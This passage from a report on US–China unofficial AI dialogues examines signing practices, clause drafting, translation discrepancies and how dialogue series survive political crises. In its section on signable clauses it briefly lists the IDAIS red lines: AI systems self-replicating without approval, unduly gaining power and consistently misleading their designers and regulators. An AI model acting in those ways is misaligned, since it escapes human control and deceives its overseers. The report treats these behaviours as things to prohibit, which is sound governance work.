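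| Signed statement (IDAIS in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai) | Each signer | The signers | It leaves disputed points out |
| Recommendations with a delegation list (National Committee) | The two delegations as groups | All 24 delegates | It attributes some claims to one side |
| Separate papers (Brookings and CISS) | Each paper's authors or publisher | Two American authors; most of the Chinese team | Readers have to compare the papers |
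| Organizers' summary (CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue) | The two host institutions | No participants | It mentions differences in general terms |

A signature is the clearest commitment, but a list of signatures doesn't show which clauses caused arguments. The National Committee's agreement uses "both sides agreed" where the delegations agreed, and attributes a disputed point to the people who held it. For example, Chinese participants described their country's limits on rare-earth exports as a response to American chip controls, and the Americans didn't have to accept that description. Each delegation also made an awkward admission. The Americans recognized that the export limits hurt the US semiconductor and defense industries, and the Chinese acknowledged that the limits could reduce China's market share. The document lists the delegates but doesn't specify whether each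 of them accepts every sentence.

Separate papers let each team include things the other would refuse to sign. Hass and Kahl wrote that the United States "maintains a notable lead over China" in AI for national security, a line that Chinese co-authors would probably have deleted. They also listed human control over nuclear weapons among the points both teams had agreed on. The Tsinghua CISS report doesn't mention this point, but it does list unpredictable systems, bias, and misuse by hackers and terrorists. The two papers don't show whether the Chinese team disagreed about nuclear weapons or thought the subject too sensitive to publish. The second explanation seems likelier, because Xi endorsed the same principle seven months later.

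After talks in Munich in February 2026, the Chinese team divided responsibility further. Tsinghua CISS published six papers on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, each under one author's name, so nobody had to answer for a colleague's views.

A summary written by the organizers exposes participants the least, but it is the weakest evidence that they agreed. The hosts of the China–Europe series report that experts acknowledged different "priorities and perspectives on certain issues" but do not name the issues.

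Institutions can also sign in place of individuals. After Track II discussions on biosecurity, an officer from the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and one from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington signed a joint statement for their organizations. Several networks and institutions, including the Beijing think tank Grandview, issued *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (European Leadership Network, 2026), which concerns nuclear weapons. Organizers can also take responsibility for a text themselves. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) drew on discussions among more than 100 experts, but only the conference's secretariat adopted the principles.

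#### Does being listed mean endorsing?

The 2026 Singapore Consensus names more than 100 contributors, whom readers could easily mistake for signatories. Casper and Mindermann describe them as conference participants who contributed in their individual capacities. The report aims to bring together points of "broad consensus", so someone may have commented on one chapter and disagreed with another. A person's name on the list is therefore only weak evidence that they support a particular recommendation.

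This looser form is easier to sign than a call for new laws, which many of the contributors would find hard to put their names to. The contributors include staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, the European Union's AI Office and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

An organizer who lists contributors should explain beside the list what being listed means. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) is a good model. It states that its red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants" but gathered notable support in group discussions.

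### From first draft to release

Some groups draft quickly. At IDAIS's London meeting in April 2026, the participants wrote and signed their statement within three days, according to Tsinghua University. The Singapore Consensus took longer. Its writers started from the previous year's edition and other lists of research priorities, sent a draft to the steering committee and all participants, revised it several times after written and spoken comments, and published it in July, two months after the conference. The National Committee's agreement is dated October 2025 but mentions a TikTok deal that came after the dialogue, so someone was still editing it after the dialogue ended.

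No organizer seems to have published a full account of how a US–China AI statement was negotiated, so the procedure below combines these examples with ordinary precautions.

1. *Send a text in advance.* The hosts exchange outlines, then send all participants a short draft in both languages two or three weeks ahead. If only one host writes it, the other delegation may spend the meeting resisting it.

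2. *Appoint a small drafting group.* Two people from each side are enough, provided at least one on each side reads both languages well. The full meeting discusses what the text should recommend and leaves the exact wording to this group.

3. *Agree on a rule for consensus.* The hosts can give everyone a veto, or let people decline to sign without blocking the others. The choice matters a great deal, as the calculation below shows.

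4. *Allow time to consult at home.* A scientist at a state institute may need permission to sign, and a company employee may need to ask a lawyer. They should ask whether they may sign, not invite their employer or government to rewrite the text. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the announcement of the Beijing statement, appeared six days after that meeting ended, and the announcement from Venice appeared after seven. The organizers don't say whether signers used the time to consult anyone.

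5. *Add a disclaimer.* It might read: "We sign as individuals. We list our institutions only to identify ourselves, and neither they nor our governments have approved this text." The idea is an old one. Gardels recalls that Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell appealed to scientists in 1955 "not as members of this or that nation" but as human beings.

6. *Finish both language versions before anyone signs.* If the hosts want the two versions to be equally valid, the drafting group has to compare them line by line.

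7. *Release the text in stages.* Signers see the final version first, then both governments receive it on the same day, and journalists get it last. In Beijing, the scientists presented their statement to Chinese officials the day after they finished it, almost a week before the public announcement. They don't seem to have briefed American officials at the same time, which a US–China dialogue should do.

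The consensus rule matters because giving everyone a veto can make even rare objections likely to block a text. Suppose 30 participants are considering a text with ten clauses, and each person has an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to any one clause. If every participant has a veto, the chance that the whole text is approved is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If people can decline to sign instead, each has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, chance of accepting all ten clauses, so about 27 of the 30 would sign.

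A clause that troubles one Chinese participant from a state institute will probably trouble the others from such institutes too, so most of one delegation could refuse to sign a text that everyone in the other signs. The hosts can guard against this by agreeing to publish only if, say, two-thirds of each delegation signs.

### What makes a clause signable

Under the Beijing statement's first red line, AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves unless a human explicitly approves and helps. Both sides could sign this partly because it is about AI systems and doesn't accuse any country or company. It describes behavior that engineers can test for, and signers don't have to agree about when very advanced AI will arrive or whose models are most dangerous. The exception for human approval also makes it acceptable to companies that use AI to help build new models.

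That exception leaves open the important question of whose approval is needed, since a single engineer's would satisfy the wording. It has also become harder to apply. Casper and Mindermann report that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

The other four red lines each contain a word of degree. AI systems should not "unduly" increase their own power, "substantially" help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious" losses, or "consistently" mislead designers and regulators about the other dangers. These words make agreement easier because two scientists can sign the same sentence with different thresholds in mind. The red line on weapons also refers to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which both countries have already joined.

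#### Repairing a clause

Suppose an American participant proposed this sentence for a statement on cyberattacks:

> Chinese companies must stop giving terrorists free AI models that they can use to attack American hospitals.

The worry behind it is reasonable, but no Chinese participant could sign it. The table shows how the drafting group might repair each part.

| Original words | Why a Chinese participant would refuse | Replacement |
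|---|---|---|
| "Chinese companies" | They blame one country | "Developers in every country" |
| "must stop giving terrorists free AI models" | They treat publishing a model as deliberate help, and would rule out open models | "should have independent experts test their most capable models before release, and delay the release if the danger is serious" |
| "American hospitals" | They count only one side's victims | "hospitals and other essential services" |

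The repaired clause might read:

> Before releasing their most capable models, developers in every country should have independent experts test whether criminals could use them to attack hospitals and other essential services. If the danger is serious, developers should delay the release.

This version is more polite and also more useful, because it covers closed American models too. It also contains a word of degree, so the signers would still have to decide what counts as "serious".

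The scientists in London handled a similar problem in the same way. Their statement, which appears in both languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for testing and possible delays for any model with dangerous cyber abilities. They say delays matter particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release. Chinese companies publish many such models, but this reason is technical and would apply equally to American ones.

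A statement can name countries if it treats them alike. The London signers say that the United States and China "in particular" have a responsibility to coordinate. The National Committee's delegations went further and recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centers or critical infrastructure. They even agreed on a request to the United States alone, which "should consider" making it easier for Chinese scholars in AI and semiconductors to get conference visas. The American delegation probably found that wording easier to accept than "must" would have been.

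### When the English and Chinese texts differ

Participants can sign the same statement but endorse different things if a translation changes its meaning. The Venice statement has several examples of such changes. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) prints the English original with an official Chinese translation.

| Subject | English | Chinese, translated literally |
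|---|---|---|
| When developers must show that a powerful model is safe | Before deploying it | When its capabilities exceed a threshold; the summary doesn't say "before deploying" |
| Testing before release | It is "not sufficient" | *Current* testing is far from sufficient |
| Methods for checking compliance | States can enforce them mutually, with incentives and penalties | States can supervise one another's use of them, with rewards and penalties |
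| When AI may match human intelligence | Many experts think "imminently" | Many experts think "sooner" than the coming decades |

The difference over timing could matter most. A Chinese official who read only the summary of proposals might think a company could release a powerful model first and justify its safety later, although both versions also call for independent audits before deployment. The second row matters too, because the English implies that no test before release is enough on its own, while the Chinese could mean that better tests would be enough.

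The Chinese version of a joint statement is sometimes stronger than the English. In the 2023 statement from Ditchley Park, which CHAI published in both languages, the English says AI "may" pose an existential risk to humanity, while the Chinese says it will. The English says developers "should" satisfy regulators that their systems won't cross red lines, while the Chinese says they "must" do so and also obtain the regulators' approval.

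In the English version of the London statement, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences of about tenfold look like a slip, since Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands instead of thousands and translators often misplace a zero.

A footnote in the same statement is more likely to cause a political dispute. In the English version, "non-state actors" include criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while in the Chinese version they are actors that no government has authorized. A gang of hackers that a government had authorized would arguably be a non-state actor in English but not in Chinese. If the two governments based an agreement on this text, they could disagree about whether it covered the gang.

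Even a summary can show more agreement in one language than in another. In the English summary of the China–Europe dialogue, participants "identified a common set of risks", while in Tsinghua CISS's Chinese version they discussed the risks.

The drafting group can catch most of these problems by asking a bilingual colleague who hasn't seen the English version to translate the Chinese back into English. The group would then check every number, every definition, and every "may", "should" and "must". If a word has no good equivalent, the group can print the original and explain it. The National Committee's English text does this with *anquan* (安全), which can mean safety or security, and explains how the two countries' uses differ.

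### What signers risk

A signature stays public even when circumstances change. For example, Zhipu AI's chief executive signed the Beijing statement ten months before the US government put his company on the Entity List. Critics could then accuse the Western signers, who had done nothing wrong, of allying themselves with the head of a blacklisted company. Chinese signers face a similar problem if their government turns against a position they have endorsed.

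Readers may also give a statement more authority than its signers intended. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists the IDAIS statement from Beijing as "enacted", although no government adopted it. Putting a disclaimer in the first paragraph rather than in a footnote would help prevent that mistake, because an archive may leave out footnotes.

Organizers can let participants sign with a job title, sign without one, or contribute to the discussion without signing. The signatory list that CHAI published in 2023 includes Karine Perset, who worked on AI policy at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), by name only. She may have wanted to avoid suggesting that the OECD had approved the text.

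Organizers also need to protect people who refuse to sign. If they publish lists of both attendees and signers, anyone can work out who declined. They should publish only the list of signers, or ask everyone beforehand whether they accept that risk.

There seem to be no public reports of anyone withdrawing a signature from an IDAIS statement or explaining a refusal to sign one. The lack of reports is weak evidence of how often people refuse, because someone who objects can quietly stay off the list. The clearest refusal in the older Track II record involved a statement by Southeast Asian institutes on the 1997 coup in Cambodia, which was never issued. That statement criticized a particular government's conduct, which the IDAIS statements avoid.

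Official reactions are easier to find but hard to interpret. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American AI safety institute MIRI, quotes a 2026 speech in which Xi called for better measures "to forestall loss of control". He didn't credit the scientists and may have reached that position through other advisers. But his words make it easier for a Chinese expert to sign a statement about loss of control, since the phrase now has the president's approval.

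### Are signable statements too vague to matter?

A skeptic might say that a text both sides can sign probably doesn't commit anyone to anything. A Futurism writer made a related criticism of the Venice statement, calling it "relatively vague" about the exact risks and how they might arise. This is partly unfair, because the statement refers readers to the Beijing red lines, which describe particular dangers. But those red lines have no numerical thresholds, so a regulator could not enforce them as written.

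Several other clauses are more specific than the objection suggests:

- *Money.* In Beijing the signers asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.
- *Trade.* They also proposed that a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI rules.
- *Shutdown.* The 2023 signers wanted any AI system that crossed a red line switched off immediately, along with every copy.
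- *Biology.* The Chinese arms-control association and NTI called for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and of the customers who place them. They also said that nobody should ever create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.
- *Law.* In London the signers wanted rules on testing and delayed release in a legal compact, and not only in voluntary promises.

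Some of these clauses contain qualifications that governments could use to avoid acting. One calls for mandatory DNA screening "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", which might let a government with weak laws do very little. The ban on mirror life has no such qualification, perhaps because neither country has anything to gain from creating it.

The demands have also become less specific. The scientists asked for a third of research budgets in 2023 and again in Beijing. In Venice they proposed funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of such spending, and the London statement gives no proportion. The organizers don't explain the change. It may reflect a different purpose, since the London meeting dealt mainly with urgent defenses against cyberattacks and biological misuse.

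There is no public evidence that a government adopted any of these clauses because of the statements. The clearest sign of their influence is that the World Economic Forum (2025) cites the Beijing statement when proposing red lines for AI behavior, such as a ban on unauthorized self-replication.

The London signers also predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, or by about April 2027. Anyone will be able to check whether this happens, and if it doesn't, critics can blame the named scientists for a failed prediction.

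## How does a series survive a crisis between the two states?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue held 14 meetings between October 2019 and February 2026, through a pandemic, a crisis over Taiwan and a tariff war. They became less frequent at the worst times, then more frequent again.

### Fourteen rounds in six years

The dates below come from CISS, the Tsinghua host, and the intervals are rounded to the nearest month.

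| Round | Date and place | Months since previous round | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019, Beijing | — | US–China trade war |
| 2 | 14 February 2020, Munich | 4 | Covid-19 spreading in China |
| 3 | 26–27 October 2020, online | 8 | Pandemic travel limits |
| 4 | 20 April 2021, online | 6 | Biden had taken office in January |
| 5 | 30 October 2021, online | 6 | — |
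| 6 | 7 April 2022, online | 5 | — |
| 7 | Before 10 August 2023 | Unknown | Pelosi's Taiwan visit, August 2022; balloon incident, February 2023 |
| 8 | 29 September 2023, Milan | 18 since round 6 | Two months before the Biden–Xi summit in California |
| 9 | February 2024, Munich | 4 or 5 | — |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024, Bali | 4 | Official AI talks in Geneva the month before |
| 11 | 7 October 2024, Venice | 4 | US election campaign |
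| 12 | 13–14 February 2025, Munich | 4 | Trump had returned to office in January |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025, Dubai | 9 | Tariffs from April; trade truce on 30 October |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026, Munich | 3 | — |

CISS later dated the third round to 31 October 2020, but it had published its account of the meeting on 30 October (CISS, 2020), so the earlier date must be right.

The first and fourteenth rounds were 2,303 days apart, so the average interval between rounds was 177 days, or just under six months. Most intervals were close to or below that average, but there was an eight-month gap at the start of the pandemic and a nine-month gap in 2025. There was also at least one long gap in 2022–23. Rounds six and eight were 540 days apart, so at least one of the two intervals between them lasted 270 days (about nine months) or more.

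During that period Pelosi visited Taiwan, and US forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. It is unclear when the seventh round took place relative to these events. Tsinghua CISS had counted seven rounds by 10 August 2023, when the terminology working group set up at the seventh round first met. CISS also reports that experts had proposed glossary terms by February 2023, which might mean that the seventh round had already happened, but that date could be a mistake. The two teams may have met within weeks of the balloon incident or waited for tensions to ease.

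Xiao and Zhu (2024) claim in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even when relations were at their worst. This can't be quite right, because only three rounds took place in 2022 and 2023 combined. Xiao and Zhu may have been counting smaller meetings. The experts did meet between rounds at least once, when the terminology group met online on 19 September 2023, ten days before the Milan round (CISS, 2023).

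The political crises may not have caused all the delays. China's borders stayed largely closed until January 2023, and John Allen, who chaired the American side, resigned as president of Brookings in June 2022. The hosts haven't explained the gap in 2025. The Dubai round opened 16 days after Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, but the hosts had probably begun arranging flights and visas for more than 30 people before the truce.

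### Why did the series survive?

Participants and observers usually credit a series' survival to mutual interest, private money, stable teams, low publicity and meetings in third countries. Each explanation is plausible, but none is enough on its own.

Xiao Qian gave the fullest account of mutual interest at the Brookings Institution in January 2025. Xiao said both teams thought military AI was extremely important and believed that China and the United States could not risk misunderstanding each other about it. Xiao also admitted that new sanctions made the dialogue harder. Mutual interest explains why the experts wanted to continue, but it didn't keep the official AI talks going after Geneva.

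Private funding kept the series out of government budgets, but either government could still have discouraged its citizens from attending. Xiao and Zhu report that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. The series may therefore have survived partly because officials found it useful, or at least harmless. Participants mention this explanation less often, perhaps because it makes the dialogue sound less independent.

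The working teams were fairly stable. The Center for International Security and Strategy reports that Ryan Hass moderated a session at the fifth round in 2021 and helped close the twelfth in 2025. Chris Meserole stayed involved after he left Brookings to run the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He credits personal relationships with keeping the dialogue going during the pandemic, but those relationships rested on only two in-person meetings, in Beijing and Munich. Either a little contact in person is enough to sustain a dialogue, or he overestimates how much that contact mattered.

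The group was discreet about what individuals said, but the dialogue itself was public knowledge. In December 2020, 14 months after the first round, Fu and Allen wrote about the series in a magazine, and the teams presented preliminary results at a forum at Tsinghua. Meserole also recalls that the group published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years, which overstates how quiet it was.

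The digital economy dialogue shows that a series can survive without low publicity or third-country venues, which casts doubt on the last two explanations. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, it met in Suzhou in December 2023, then held its seventh round in Washington in October 2024 and its eighth in Beijing a year later. The hosts publish an agreed text and a list of delegates after each of these rounds. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue met only online between October 2020 and April 2022, so neutral venues can't explain how it survived those years.

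In China Focus, Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation on AI governance intensified under the second Trump administration. Evidence from the Brookings–Tsinghua series is mixed. The series held three rounds in 2024 and two in 2025, but attendance grew from just over 20 people in October 2021 to more than 40 in February 2026, according to CISS (2026).

Researchers cannot tell from one surviving series which of these conditions mattered, because most of them were present at once. They would need to compare it with failed series that had some of the same conditions, but organizers rarely announce that a dialogue has ended. Organizers could help by publishing the dates of all their rounds, including postponed ones, and the reasons for each delay.

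### Dialogues that stopped

Cold War science offers an example of a limited protest. In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, the Soviet government sent the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov into internal exile. The US National Academy of Sciences responded by suspending joint seminars with the Soviet Academy of Sciences, though individual scientists could still decide whether to visit. In the same year, the American academy created a committee on international security and arms control, which began regular talks with Soviet scientists in 1981, while Sakharov was still in exile. The academy seems to have decided that nuclear war was too dangerous a subject to include in its boycott.

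Contacts between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories ended more completely. In the mid-1990s their scientists began working together on protecting nuclear materials and verifying arms control agreements. The program collapsed around May 1999, when a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American nuclear weapons designs. China denied it. NATO aircraft also bombed China's embassy in Belgrade that month, so relations would have been bad even without the report. The two governments later resumed work on nuclear security and opened a joint training center in Beijing in 2016.

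The laboratories belonged to the two governments, so this was not a Track II dialogue. But AI experts who discuss technical safety could face similar accusations if a company's model weights were stolen. An organizer who kept each meeting's agenda, cleared talks and disclosure rules could at least show what participants were allowed to discuss.

#### The Dartmouth Conference

The Dartmouth Conference, a series of unofficial meetings between prominent Americans and Soviets, began in 1960. Its third meeting was under way in Massachusetts in October 1962 when President Kennedy announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. The participants decided to keep talking. But the series later went more than four years without a meeting, from 1964 to 1969, as the Vietnam War escalated.

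Harold Saunders joined in the early 1980s and helped lead the conference's task force on regional conflicts. From that experience he developed "sustained dialogue", in which the same people meet repeatedly and work through five stages. They decide to take part, describe the problems between them, examine the relationships behind those problems, plan steps to change those relationships, and act on the plan. Members remember their earlier discussions, so each meeting can start where the last one ended.

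Saunders expected groups to move back and forth between stages. After a crisis, a group that had been drafting proposals might need a day for each side to explain how it now saw the other. An organizer should allow time for this, because participants who have just watched their governments threaten each other may not be ready to go back to editing definitions.

### Choices in a crisis

Before a crisis begins, the co-chairs should agree on how they would respond. They might promise to speak to each other within 48 hours of a serious incident and to say nothing publicly about the dialogue until they have. The table lists their main options, which they can combine.

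| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone | Travel is unsafe, or participants cannot get permission | A delay without a new date can become permanent |
| Move | One country has become risky or embarrassing to visit | New visas, new costs and possibly a new host |
| Go online | Contact matters more than depth or privacy | Participants have little informal time and may speak less freely |
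| Shrink to the co-chairs | Most members can't afford to be seen at a meeting | Everything depends on two people |
| Discuss the crisis | It concerns the group's subject, or will distract people anyway | It can take over the agenda |
| Stop in protest | A participant has been harmed, or a host shares responsibility | Restarting may be slow, and the wrong people may suffer |

The Brookings–Tsinghua series kept running for two years by going online, and the online rounds covered difficult subjects. According to CISS (2022), in October 2021 the group went through five imagined escalations involving AI and autonomous weapons, and in April 2022 it discussed how to test military AI before using it.

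The digital economy dialogue shows how to discuss a crisis without letting it take over the meeting. Its 2024 text opens with a section on what had changed since the last round. The two sides agreed that their technology industries were drifting apart because both governments had security and economic worries. The Chinese participants then listed their grievances, including chip controls, the effort to force a sale of TikTok and the growing US list of restricted companies. After recording these, the group could move on to recommendations. A dialogue on AI safety could likewise give each side 20 minutes to state its grievances first.

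Suppose an AI-controlled drone from one country hits the other's ship three weeks before a round on military accidents, and a sailor dies. The co-chairs might replace the planned scenario, which now looks too much like the real event, and ask each delegation who can still attend. Participants wouldn't know enough to decide who was at fault, but they could discuss what evidence each navy would need to believe it was an accident, and whether either government could provide that evidence without revealing military secrets.

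If the co-chairs do postpone, they should set a new date at once, even a tentative one. They should also keep some small task going, such as a monthly call between two people editing the glossary.

### Does continuing reward bad conduct?

Some people think it is wrong to continue a dialogue after the other government does something serious, such as detaining a scholar or attacking a hospital's computers. Meetings bring prestige, information and contacts. If they continue as though nothing had happened, that government may conclude that its behavior has no consequences. It can also use photographs of foreign experts at the meetings to suggest that nobody minded.

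The usual argument for continuing to meet is that both countries benefit if a dialogue about preventing AI accidents works, so a country that walks out also punishes itself. The experts who attend usually had no part in the decision that caused the outrage, and the officials who made it may be glad to see the meetings stop. Governments are also most likely to misread each other during a crisis. When US forces shot down the Chinese balloon, for example, military talks were still suspended, and China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

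The case for continuing to meet is convincing in most crises, in which governments quarrel over tariffs, chips or Taiwan and no participant has been harmed. It is much weaker if a participant is the victim. If Chinese police detained an American member, the others could hardly meet in Beijing the following month, and Chinese colleagues might be in danger if they spoke up for the detainee. The American host should then suspend the full meetings and explain privately what would allow them to resume, such as the member's release. A public demand might add pressure, but could also make it harder for officials to back down. The co-chairs can stay in touch, since they may be able to help.

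Organizers should also let individuals stay away without losing their place in the series. Some members may have friends who were affected by the crisis, or think that attending would be wrong even if the dialogue is useful. The American academy set a good precedent in 1980 when it let individual scientists decide for themselves about visits.

### Slower threats

A series can also end without a crisis, because the money runs out or the people who cared about it leave. These threats are easier to prepare for.

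#### Losing a funder

If a series meets every six months and a new grant takes a year to arrange, the organizer needs enough money in reserve for two rounds and the staff who prepare them. If the reserve is too small, the group can meet online for a year. It also helps to divide the work into phases, as the Brookings–Tsinghua hosts do, because the end of a phase is a natural time to bring in new members, drop topics that are no longer useful and ask funders to renew. At the fifth Brookings–Tsinghua round, participants agreed to plan the next phase, and the sixth round opened phase three.

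Organizers should also warn funders that progress will be uneven. Hass told Brookings that the dialogue has had sudden jumps in productivity between meetings that seemed to achieve nothing. A donor who judges the series by one poor round might leave just before it becomes productive. However, any organizer could make the same argument for a series that had stopped working.

#### Replacing the founders

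Fu Ying and John Allen, who started the project, both spoke at the sixth round in April 2022. By the Milan round in September 2023, Colin Kahl was speaking for the American side, according to CISS (2023). He had left the Pentagon only that summer, so he could not have spent years learning the role beside Allen, and Hass and Meserole provided the continuity instead.

The change has been more gradual on the Chinese side. Fu was still giving speeches in February 2025, and Da Wei, the director of CISS, spoke in Dubai that November, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

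Organizers should plan the handover from a founder to a new chair. The new chair can attend two rounds as deputy, lead a session at the second and visit the other host before taking over. The founder should introduce the new chair to their contacts among officials and donors. The two sides should not change chairs in the same year.

Organizers can also look for successors outside their own series. CISS works with the National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), a New York nonprofit, on a group for younger scholars from both countries. NCAFP's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026) describes the group as a space for building relationships. Its members would come to an AI dialogue already knowing some of their counterparts, though they may not know much about AI.

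Staff turnover gets less attention than a crisis between the two states but can do a series as much damage. The coordinator often knows which participants need extra time for travel approval, who has stopped speaking to whom and which interpreter understands weapons terms. At least two people at each host institution should know this. They should pass on sensitive details in conversation, because a file on participants' private difficulties could hurt those participants if it leaked.

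#### When official talks begin

Donors and participants may wonder why they need an unofficial dialogue once governments are talking. CISS raised this question within weeks of the May 2026 summit at *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), its event on what Track II should do after official talks resumed.

The only earlier test is encouraging, because the series continued after official talks began. The Bali round took place a month after the official meeting in Geneva, with more than 30 people from the two teams, according to CISS (2024). Another round followed in Venice in October and included a session on the risks of advanced AI (CISS, 2024). With three rounds, 2024 was the busiest year in the series. But the official talks lapsed after one meeting, so they had little chance to replace the unofficial ones.

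Shortly before Geneva, Xiao and Zhu suggested dividing the work between governments and Track II. They expected governments to find general AI governance easier to discuss than military AI, and wanted Track II to keep working on weapons and on slow research, such as classifying weapons by how much they can do without human control. Bessent's November 2026 announcement about human involvement in military decisions has made that forecast partly out of date, but the two presidents left the details open.

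Sun Chenghao of CISS proposes a more specific task in the report by Xiao and colleagues. The two countries could extend their agreement on human control of nuclear weapons to other strategic weapons, and Track II experts could start by working out which weapons to include. If officials later took up the question, the experts could give both governments their list, including the weapons they disagreed about, and move on to another problem.
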